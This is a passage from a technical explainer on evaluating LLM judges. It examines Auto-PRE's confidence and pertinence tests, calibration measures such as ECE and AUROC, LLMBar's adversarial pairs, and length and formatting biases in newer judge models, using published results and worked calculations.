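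Models of similar strength can also produce an easy pair. If Claude names the wrong town in a summary and GPT-4 names the right one, anyone who has read the report can easily choose between them. A supposedly easy pair can be hard because a weak model may reply to a greeting as well as a strong one does. The test uses averages, so it can tolerate some misplaced pairs, but each one shrinks the gap that a good judge should show. Evaluators can check their sets by timing people on a sample of each, as Feng and colleagues did for Sage.

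A clear difference in difficulty can also come from features that have little to do with quality. RWKV's dialogue doesn't look like a news summary, so a judge might confidently reject it for its format without comparing its content with the report.

### Judges that hide their probabilities

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic provided none for Claude, and OpenAI provided none for its reasoning models while reasoning was switched on. For such models, Chen and colleagues ask the judge to choose one of five confidence labels, which they convert to numbers from 1 to 5. The scale differs from that of −log *p*, but this doesn't affect Ps if the evaluator uses the same method for both of a judge's sets.

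Stated confidence and token probabilities don't measure quite the same thing. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models how sure they were of their answers and later let them commit to an answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while token probabilities, once calibrated, were more closely tied to correctness. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but the results suggest that a model can pass the difficulty test with one measure of confidence and fail it with the other.

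Small models may not vary their stated confidence enough for the test to work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A judge that always chose the top confidence label would have the same average confidence on both sets and fail. If it chose that label nearly every time, the few answers with other labels would decide the result.

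Token probabilities can be just as uninformative when the judge writes an explanation first, because the explanation has usually determined the verdict before the judge states it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely judges spread their probability over the possible verdicts. When GPT-4o chose between two answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the average spread was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini return its analysis and verdict in JSON, a structured data format, and at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999.

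Limiting the judge to one word, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but the judge may behave differently when it can explain its verdict. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better RewardBench answer 68.9% of the time with an explanation and 58.9% without. If a judge will explain its verdicts in real use, a one-word test measures its confidence under different conditions, in which it is sometimes less accurate.

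Repeated runs can avoid both problems. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran each comparison ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and used the share of runs that gave the majority verdict as the judge's confidence. This works with any model and any prompt, but it takes ten times as many model calls. It also shares the weakness of repetition tests, because a judge that makes the same error every time is scored as completely confident.

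### The difference between passing and being calibrated

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

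ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 verdicts with 65% confidence, of which 24 are right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the verdicts gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, where 0 would be perfect. The result depends somewhat on the width of the bins, so Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, prefer a measure that needs no bins, though they also report ECE.

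A judge can pass the confidence test and still be very badly calibrated. A judge that is 99% confident on easy pairs and 98% confident on hard ones passes, because its average uncertainty rises from 0.01 to 0.02. If it is right only 60% of the time on both sets, its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.39.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means separation no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong. The table shows how the measures can give conflicting results, assuming equal numbers of easy and hard pairs.

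| Imaginary judge | Confidence test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% confident on easy pairs and 98% on hard ones, right on 60% of each | Pass | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 75% confident on every pair, right on 75% overall | Fail | 0 | 0.5 |
| 92% confident when right and 91% when wrong, right on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones | Pass | 0.17 | 1 |

The third judge is overconfident, but it gave all its wrong verdicts with 91% confidence, so an evaluator could discard every verdict at that level and keep only correct ones.

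If a judge is calibrated on the easy and hard sets separately, its average probability on each set equals its accuracy there, so the average will be higher on the easy set as long as the judge is more accurate on it. A clearly higher average on the hard set is therefore evidence of poor calibration if the sets are well built, but passing the confidence test gives almost no information about how good the calibration is. ECE and AUROC both require knowing which verdicts were right, so neither can replace Ps when there are no labels.

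### Auto-PRE's results

Chen and colleagues applied the test to seven candidates on three datasets. The table shows which ones passed, along with their accuracy in pairwise judging.

| Candidate judge | News summaries | Open-ended questions | Everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.7%, pass | 78.2%, pass | 80.9%, pass |
| ChatGLM-Pro | 69.5%, pass | 70.4%, pass | 74.1%, pass |
| FastChat-t5-3b | 69.2%, pass | 65.4%, pass | 66.1%, fail |
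| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.7%, pass | 60.8%, fail | 68.1%, pass |
| Baichuan2-13b | 60.6%, pass | 55.2%, pass | 62.6%, fail |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 51.3%, fail | 52.4%, fail | 52.1%, pass |
| Vicuna-7b | 51.1%, fail | 50.4%, fail | 50.0%, fail |

On news summaries, the test separated the five most accurate judges from the two that were close to guessing. It did less well on the other two tasks. On open-ended questions, it kept Baichuan2-13b and dropped the more accurate GPT-3.5-turbo. On conversation, it kept ChatGLM3-6B, which was barely better than chance, and dropped two judges that were right more than 60% of the time. Across all 21 decisions, it agreed with the human-marked exam 18 times, as often as the order-swap test did. Selecting judges by confidence alone made the panel about 5 points more accurate on conversation and 1 point more accurate on open-ended questions than using all seven judges,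 and made no difference on news summaries.

In the preprint's appendix, Chen and colleagues report that the models with reversed confidence also had lower accuracy on the human-marked exam, and conclude that the test works. For news summaries, though, the appendix gives results for only four models, and only ChatGLM3-6B had reversed confidence. This result is consistent with a general link between reversed confidence and low accuracy, but one weak model isn't enough to establish it.

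The same model's results also depended on the prompt's wording. Chen and colleagues tried two prompts that differed only in whether they began or ended with the instruction to output "one" or "two". The table shows average uncertainty, so a judge passes if its figure is lower for the easy set.

| Judge and dataset | Instruction | Easy set | Hard set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, news summaries | First | 0.609 | 0.641 | Pass |
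| ChatGLM3-6B, news summaries | Last | 0.557 | 0.502 | Fail |
| ChatGLM3-6B, open-ended questions | First | 0.264 | 0.173 | Fail |
| ChatGLM3-6B, open-ended questions | Last | 0.427 | 0.476 | Pass |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, open-ended questions | First | 0.2146 | 0.1957 | Fail |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, open-ended questions | Last | 0.2308 | 0.2304 | Fail |

ChatGLM3-6B passed on news summaries only when the instruction came first, and on open-ended questions only when it came last, so neither prompt is systematically stricter. An evaluator who tried only one prompt would have passed or failed the model without knowing that the other gave the opposite result.

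GPT-3.5-turbo failed on open-ended questions under both prompts, but only by 0.019 and 0.0004. The smaller gap corresponds to a typical probability of 0.7939 on the easy set and 0.7942 on the hard set. If each set contained 200 comparisons, as the design of the news experiments suggests, both gaps are smaller than their standard error of about 0.024. In the published paper, Chen and colleagues present this failure as a success for the automatic exam, saying that it detected unreasonable confidence that the human-marked exam had missed. But these figures are what one would expect from a judge that was equally confident on both sets. They don't show that its confidence was reversed, whether or not removing it improved the panel.

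Stated confidence was even more sensitive to the prompt. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues had ChatGLM-Pro judge 600 comparisons of news summaries, using four schemes for labelling its confidence. Two used the numbers 1 to 5, one with an explanation of each number and one without. The others used words, from "doubtful" to "absolute" and from "null" to "expert". If all four had measured the same thing, they would have ranked the comparisons in much the same order. The highest Spearman correlation, between the two schemes that used words, was 0.22. The other five were between −0.04 and 0.04.

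The test uses only averages, which can agree even when single comparisons agree weakly. ChatGLM-Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo were more confident on the easy set with both word scales. ChatGLM3-6B passed on the scale from "doubtful" to "absolute" but failed on the one from "null" to "expert". It is sensible to run the test with at least two prompts and reject a candidate only if it clearly fails under all of them.

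### How well confidence predicts correct verdicts

Later studies have used human labels or known correct answers to test whether judges' confidence is informative. Confidence ranged from misleading to very informative, depending on the judge, the task and how the researchers measured it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared three judges' verdicts with human preferences on two datasets, AlpacaEval (answers to general requests) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). Qi and colleagues asked judges whether a text supported a claim or a summary. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and other recent models on several benchmarks.

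| Study | Judge | Measure of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.46 and 0.61 |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Token probability | 0.64 and 0.73 |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Stated confidence | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen3.5, three sizes | Token probability after written analysis | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Stated probability | 0.83 to 0.91 |

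The Qwen3.5 judges tended to be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones, so accepting only their most confident verdicts would have made the results worse. GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities, however, predicted its errors well. The tasks differed, so the improvement over GPT-4-turbo isn't due only to better models. Jung and colleagues compared verdicts with human preferences, which are partly subjective, while many of Li and colleagues' items have a correct answer.

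Overconfidence is the most common finding. GPT-4-turbo agreed with human preferences on 72.4% of AlpacaEval pairs, and its ECE was about 0.22 with either token probabilities or stated confidence. Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. The table shows results for eight of them, based on stated confidence. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of average confidence.

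| Judge | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Approximate average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 89% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 89% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.4% | 30.5 | 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 95% |

For 13 of the 14 judges, the estimated average confidence is between 82% and 95%, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. More accurate judges have a lower ECE, but mainly because nearly all the judges express similarly high confidence and the more accurate ones come closer to matching it. An evaluator without labels would see only the last column, which gives hardly any indication of which judges are good.

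The accuracy figures may exaggerate the problem. A judge that guesses between two answers should be right half the time, so a score of 20% suggests that the scoring also penalised inconsistent or unusable verdicts. Li and colleagues measured a higher accuracy for GPT-4.1 on the same number of JudgeBench pairs, 71.7% rather than 63.1%.

Calibration also depends on how hard the material is. Radharapu and colleagues tested eight judges that reason before giving a verdict. For all eight, the ECE of their stated confidence was higher on JudgeBench than on RewardBench, which is easier. The most extreme case was J1 Llama 8B, a model trained specifically for judging, with an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench. High confidence looks well calibrated when nearly every verdict is right, so overconfidence shows up only on harder material. A judge like this might still pass the confidence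 test, because its confidence could fall a little on hard pairs while its accuracy fell a lot.

Li and colleagues found an even clearer case among newer models when GPT-5.4 and two other judges had to decide, without a reference text, whether 200 general responses contained false information. Their accuracy was between 53.5% and 56%, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the three, was also the most confident. For JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, the AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence didn't help identify its errors.

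Misleading style also weakens the signal. The AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.84 when the two answers in a pair were written in the same style, but 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

The most accurate judge doesn't necessarily have the most informative confidence. In Li and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 94.3%, but it gave 53% of its wrong verdicts with at least 90% confidence. For JEV, which was slightly less accurate, the share was 21%. Some of Gemini's misplaced confidence came from position bias, since more than half of the verdicts that changed after a swap had at least 90% confidence in the original order. Averaging its probabilities over both orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91. Evaluators who already run the swap test can do this without running the judge again.

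Evidence on whether reasoning improves calibration is mixed. The three most accurate and best-calibrated judges in Tian and colleagues' study were all reasoning models. However, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that allowing models to reason for longer made them more overconfident. Those models assessed how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, so the result may not carry over to comparing answers. Still, it suggests that evaluators should fix the amount of reasoning before they measure a judge's confidence.

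Jung and colleagues improved their judges' confidence estimates with a method they call simulated annotators. They prompted the judge with five different sets of example comparisons labelled with human preferences, one set at a time, and averaged the probabilities it gave. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.095 and AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.723. When they replaced the human preferences with random ones, ECE was 0.113 and AUROC 0.705, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt and averaging, which requires no human labels. They report results with random preferences only for GPT-4-turbo, so the method may not work as well without human labels on weaker judges.

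### Choosing judges or trusting single verdicts

An evaluator can use confidence to choose judges, as in Auto-PRE, or to decide which of a chosen judge's verdicts to accept. The evidence is stronger for the second use.

The confidence test may have become much less useful for choosing judges, because newer models would probably all pass it. Li and colleagues used one rule to set a confidence threshold for each of six inexpensive judges, then reported the share of each judge's verdicts that reached its threshold. For every judge, the share was much smaller on JudgeBench than on the easier RewardBench, falling from 75% to 35% for JEV, from 48% to 8% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 97% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. This isn't quite the same test, since the benchmarks differ in content as well as difficulty. But because all six judges were less confident on the harder benchmark, a pass-or-fail result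 would not have separated them, even though their accuracy on it ranged from 64% to 79%.

For single verdicts, the evaluator needs only a judge whose confidence is usually lower when it is wrong. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict if its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. This combination was right on 93.4% of 1,610 pairs and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right on 92.5%. JEV alone was right on 90.9%. Qi and colleagues instead flagged verdicts for human review, based mainly on whether the judge's written reasoning agreed with its verdict. On three factual checks, flagging 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts caught 71% to 88% of its errors.

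But choosing a threshold requires labels. Jung and colleagues wanted a judge's accepted verdicts to agree with human preferences at least 90% of the time. When they treated GPT-4-turbo's confidence as its probability of agreeing with humans and accepted every verdict above 0.9, they met this target in only 42% of 1,000 trials. They then used 500 human-labelled comparisons to set the threshold, starting with the strictest and lowering it as long as they remained statistically confident of meeting the target. With three judges of increasing strength, this procedure met the target in 90.8% of trials but left 44% of the comparisons without a verdict.

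A confidence threshold that works on one kind of material may fail on another. To stay within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, Li and colleagues could accept all of JEV's verdicts on RewardBench but only 10% on JudgeBench. They recommend setting the threshold separately for each kind of material, using about 100 labels and allowing for sampling error. A standard correction to JEV's confidence scores, fitted to a small labelled sample, made its probabilities better on one of three tasks and worse on the other two. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier research on judges' confidence had not tested whether such corrections transfer from one task to another.

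An evaluator with no labels can still use confidence to choose which verdicts to check, for example by sending the least confident fifth to a stronger judge or a person. If the judge's AUROC is well above 0.5, this will catch more errors than checking a random fifth. This method won't show how accurate the remaining verdicts are, and it can fail completely on material like the general responses on which GPT-5.4 failed.

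Where labels are available, a weak judge can also be worth keeping because it can improve a panel's confidence estimates. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares panels of only the most accurate judges with full panels whose combined confidence was corrected using labelled examples. On four benchmarks, the full panels usually gave better estimates of how likely each verdict was to be right. A weak judge can contribute by disagreeing on uncertain items, and its errors can be useful if they are regular enough. For example, reversing the verdicts of a judge that picks the wrong answer 80% of the time makes them right 80% of the time, but labels are needed to know that the verdicts should be reversed.

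## Testing whether a judge ignores superficial quality

The pertinence score (Pp) measures how often a judge prefers a relevant but plainer answer over a well-written but irrelevant one. A judge that always picks the longer answer passes the order-swap test but should fail this one if the irrelevant answers are longer.

### Building the pairs

Chen and colleagues build and score the test as follows:

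1. Take a question, Q, from the dataset.
2. Make a second question, Q′, that resembles Q but needs a different answer. Either ask a strong model to rewrite Q, or find another question in the same dataset.
3. Have one model answer Q. This is the relevant answer.
4. Have another model, ideally a better writer, answer Q′. This is the irrelevant answer.
5. Show the judge Q with both answers and ask which is better. The judge never sees Q′.
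6. Repeat this for *m* questions and count how often the judge picks the relevant answer.

Pp = number of pairs in which the judge prefers the relevant answer ÷ *m*

The judge passes if Pp exceeds the pass mark. When GPT-4 did the rewriting, it mostly replaced the key words of the question:

| Original question (Q) | Rewritten question (Q′) |
|---|---|
| What is the best Fantasy Football Platform? | What is the top Fantasy Baseball App? |
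| Could someone define Christian for me? | Can anyone explain the concept of Buddhism to me? |
| What do photojournalists do? | What do marine biologists do? |

A judge that reads the first question should prefer one plain sentence naming a football platform to an elegant guide to baseball apps. In the news task, Q is the report, so the irrelevant answer summarises an altered version of the report or a different report.

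Evaluators should show every pair in both orders, so that a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 0.5. ChatGLM3-6B seems to have done this on news summaries. Chen and colleagues published twelve scores for it with the instruction at the end of the prompt. Nine are exactly 0.500 and the other three are within 0.005 of that. Scores this close to 0.5 point to position bias rather than the random guessing that Chen and colleagues compare them to, because a judge that guessed on 200 comparisons would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.035. A judge misled by good writing would score below 0.5.

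Order-swap consistency limits Pp just as it limits accuracy. If Pc is the judge's consistency on these pairs, Pp can't exceed (1 + Pc) ÷ 2. A low Pp may therefore reflect only the inconsistency that the swap test already measures. To check whether superficial quality also sways the judge, an evaluator can take the pairs on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders and count how often that answer was the relevant one.

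### Where the correct verdict comes from

The pairs don't need human labels, because one answer responds to the judge's question, Q, and the other to a different question, Q′. This assumes that the answer to Q′ doesn't also answer Q, and that the answer to Q is reasonable.

The first assumption can fail even in the football example. Several companies run both football and baseball games, so an answer that recommends one of them for baseball could also be right for football. The assumption is even more likely to fail for short replies in everyday conversation, since a reply like "That sounds great" fits many conversations.

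Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) used much the same construction in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* to build LLMBar, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues later used to check Sage. Their examples show that both assumptions can fail. In one, GPT-4 rewrote a question about why people feel remorse over immoral actions as one about why they feel guilt over unethical behaviour, so a good answer to either question also answers the other.

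In another pair, the question asked for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The relevant answer was "144", which is wrong. The irrelevant answer explained how to calculate the surface area of any cube and gave the correct formula. A sensible judge might well have preferred the irrelevant answer, and would have lost a point for it. Zeng and colleagues found the error by hand and changed "144" to "96".

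Auto-PRE's procedure has no manual check of this kind. If the expected verdict is wrong for 5 pairs in 100, a judge that always chooses sensibly scores only 0.95. This error hardly matters when one candidate scores 0.85 and another 0.50, but it makes small differences near the top of the scale meaningless.

### Choosing the writers

The irrelevant answer is supposed to be better written, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. The result depends on which models write the two answers. The table shows how three candidate judges scored on open-ended questions (NF_CATS) with four pairs of answer-writing models, when GPT-4 rewrote the questions and the instruction came first in the prompt.

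| Relevant answer by | Irrelevant answer by | ChatGLM-Pro | GPT-3.5-turbo | FastChat-t5-3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | FastChat-t5-3b | 1.000 | 0.895 | 0.853 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.918 | 0.803 | 0.845 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.848 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Baichuan2-13b | 0.845 | 0.600 | 0.868 |

In the first row, the relevant answer comes from the best model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and the irrelevant one from a model near the bottom. Relevance and good writing favour the same answer, so a judge that scores only the writing can do well. The third row follows the intended design, because GPT-3.5-turbo ranked 5th on the leaderboard and ChatGLM2-6B 18th. As judges, ChatGLM-Pro scores 20 points lower there than in the first row and GPT-3.5-turbo 17 points lower. FastChat-t5-3b scores about the same throughout.

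Chen and colleagues also had each candidate write its own irrelevant answers, assuming that a model finds its own writing good. They conclude that this works, since most scores on news summaries barely changed. FastChat-t5-3b is an exception. When the instruction came last and GPT-4 wrote the relevant summaries, it scored 0.705 against Baichuan2-13b's irrelevant summaries, 0.680 against GPT-3.5-turbo's and 0.590 against its own. Self-preference is a likely explanation, because FastChat-t5-3b is one of the weaker writers and its summaries should have been easier to reject.

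Another drawback of self-written answers is that each candidate is tested on different pairs, and a candidate that writes badly gets an easier test. Giving all candidates the same pairs makes their scores comparable.

### Choosing the second question and the prompt

The next table shows scores on news summaries for all five candidates in the published tests. ChatGLM2-6B wrote the relevant summaries. Each irrelevant summary is either GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of a version of the report rewritten by GPT-4, or a summary of a different report drawn at random from the dataset. "First" and "last" refer to where the instruction to answer only "one" or "two" appeared in the prompt.

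| Candidate | Rewritten report, first | Rewritten report, last | Different report, first | Different report, last | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-Pro | 0.970 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 69.5% |
| FastChat-t5-3b | 0.820 | 0.640 | 0.595 | 0.530 | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.950 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 64.7% |
| Baichuan2-13b | 0.650 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.845 | 60.6% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.705 | 0.500 | 0.775 | 0.500 | 51.3% |

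A summary of a completely different report should be easier to reject, and most candidates did score higher on pairs that included one. But when the instruction came first, FastChat-t5-3b's score fell from 0.820 to 0.595 on these pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may be less sensitive to differences in relevance. That would explain an unchanged score, but not a drop of more than 0.2.

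The position of the instruction matters just as much. The preprint used a pass mark of 0.7. With rewritten reports and the instruction first, ChatGLM3-6B and FastChat-t5-3b pass and Baichuan2-13b fails. With the instruction last, all three results reverse. Neither version is clearly better, because a judge that is close to guessing passes the first and one of the two most accurate judges fails the second.

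Chen and colleagues found that the prompt mattered less on open-ended questions, possibly because the texts are shorter. But even on these questions, moving the instruction to the end raised GPT-3.5-turbo's lowest score from 0.600 to 0.738. As with the confidence test, a pass is doubtful if it depends on the position of one sentence.

The news scores also show a ceiling effect. ChatGLM-Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo scored between 0.93 and 1.00 in every version of the news test, although their accuracy differs by about 5 points. With 200 comparisons, a score of 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.014, so the test can't reliably distinguish 0.97 from 0.95. It can show that both judges recognise a summary of the wrong report, but not which is more accurate.

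On open-ended questions, the same two models scored as low as 0.755 and 0.600, which leaves room for differences between judges. One possible reason is that a judge can check the names and events in a summary of the wrong report against the text, while a one-line question gives it much less to check against.

### Does Pp predict accuracy?

This table uses the published figures for a small check. The questions are open-ended and the instruction comes first. ChatGLM2-6B wrote the relevant answers, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the irrelevant ones.

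| Candidate | Pp | Rank | Pairwise accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastChat-t5-3b | 0.848 | 1 | 65.4% | 2 |
| ChatGLM-Pro | 0.800 | 2 | 70.4% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.725 | 3 | 60.8% | 3 |
| Baichuan2-13b | 0.525 | 4 | 55.2% | 4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.490 | 5 | 52.4% | 5 |

The Spearman rank correlation depends on the differences between the two ranks, *d*, and the number of judges, *n*:

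correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

Only the top two judges change places, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. With only five judges, this isn't conclusive, because 5 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of at least 0.9. A correlation that high would therefore happen by chance about 4% of the time.

The result doesn't depend much on the choice of writers or prompt. Across all 18 published versions of the test on open-ended questions, the correlation is between 0.7 and 1.0. On news summaries, it is 0.7 or 0.8 with rewritten reports but only about 0.2 to 0.6 with unrelated ones, which supports using a close second question. But these figures all come from the same five judges, so they provide little independent confirmation. Position bias may also explain part of the correlation, since it moves both Pp and accuracy towards 0.5.

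When Chen and colleagues selected judges by pertinence alone, 17 of 21 decisions matched those of the human-marked exam, one fewer than for each of the other two tests. On open-ended questions, all seven decisions matched, and the same four judges passed both exams. On news summaries, the pertinence test kept ChatGLM3-6B and dropped the more accurate Baichuan2-13b. Compared with using all seven judges, selection by pertinence made the panel 6.5 points more accurate on conversation and 1.6 points more accurate on open-ended questions, but did not improve accuracy on news summaries.

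### LLMBar's harder pairs

LLMBar shows how much harder the same kind of test can be. Its 419 pairs include 100 "natural" ones, which Zeng and colleagues took from existing datasets, and 319 adversarial ones, in which the worse answer is meant to look better. They made the adversarial pairs in four ways:

- **Neighbor (134 pairs).** They searched the dataset for the most similar question below a maximum similarity, so that it was close to the original without meaning the same. A weak model usually wrote the relevant answer, and a stronger model or a person wrote the irrelevant one.
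- **GPTInst (92 pairs).** GPT-4 rewrote the question and ChatGPT answered the new version.
- **GPTOut (47 pairs).** GPT-4 answered the original question with instructions to seem helpful without being so.
- **Manual (46 pairs).** The researchers wrote the pairs themselves.

The first two are close to Auto-PRE's two ways of making Q′. But Zeng and colleagues then filtered the pairs. They ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts, and discarded the pair if most were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or removed faulty ones. Experts who hadn't seen the expected verdicts agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs.

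The table shows accuracy with a simple prompt that asked only for a verdict.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 79.0% | 17.9% | 29.3% |

ChatGPT's scores are far below 50%, so it usually preferred the irrelevant answer. These scores exaggerate its weakness because the filter removed the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got right. In Auto-PRE's unfiltered test on open-ended questions, GPT-3.5-turbo never scored below 0.600. The datasets and prompts differ, but filtering probably explains much of the gap.

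GPT-4's results are fairer, and they show that changing the prompt can correct part of the problem. Zeng and colleagues added a few rules, the first of which told the judge to put carrying out the instruction above everything else. GPT-4's accuracy on the Neighbor pairs rose from 64.2% to 78.7%. When they also asked for an explanation, accuracy fell to 75.0%, and they noticed that the explanations often favoured the more polished answer.

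Although these results are from 2023, adversarial pairs are still useful for telling strong judges from weak ones. The judges in the study performed similarly on three other benchmarks with human labels, but LLMBar's adversarial pairs clearly separated them. The pairs had to be checked manually, a step Auto-PRE avoids.

### Length and style bias in newer judges

Whether newer judges still need this test depends on how much superficial features affect them. *Judging the Judges* measured this effect directly in five models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with headings and lists. In other pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other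 answer.

| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Some preference for formatting is reasonable because it can make an answer easier to read. But two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges correctly chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they can detect missing content, even if some also favour longer answers just for their length.

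The newest models react differently to length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each pair of answers has a better and a worse one, and the researchers changed one of them. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed as a result, after subtracting those that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

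| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Padding added to the worse answer | 16 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 7 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 26 to 35 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while the newer judges penalized them, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length. The newer judges were also more sensitive to an emotional tone. These reactions may not all be bias. In the tone tests, both answers were correct and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so rewriting it in an emotional tone may have removed its advantage. A judge can also be right to distrust an invented citation.

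The effect of length on a judge's scores depends on the task. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges labelled how relevant passages were to a search query. Lengthening a passage of low relevance without changing its meaning tended to raise its label, while lengthening a highly relevant one could lower it. Rewriting passages in the active or passive voice had almost identical effects. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examines an LLM-based system for scoring people's written responses to test scenarios. Meaningless padding didn't raise the scores, duplicated text generally lowered them, and spelling errors had a noticeable effect only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong.

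An evaluator therefore can't assume that every judge favours long, polished answers. This is a problem for Pp, because a judge that penalises padding can score highly when the irrelevant answers are long, even if it gives little weight to relevance. The standard test adds the attractive features only to the irrelevant answer, so it can detect a judge that rewards them but not one that penalises them.

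To vary relevance and style separately, an evaluator can write a plain and a polished version of each answer, then make two sets of pairs. The first set pairs the plain relevant answer with the polished irrelevant one, and the second pairs the polished relevant answer with the plain irrelevant one. A judge that ignores style will score about the same on both sets. If it scores 0.95 on the first and 0.80 on the second, it is biased against polished answers. The standard test uses only the first set, so it would report 0.95 and not reveal the bias.

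A judge's bias can be corrected afterwards, but this needs human labels. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) start from a small set of verdicts that people have confirmed. They represent each comparison as numbers describing how the preferred answer differs from the other, and reverse the judge's verdict when this difference doesn't resemble those in the confirmed set.

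### Relevant answers that are false

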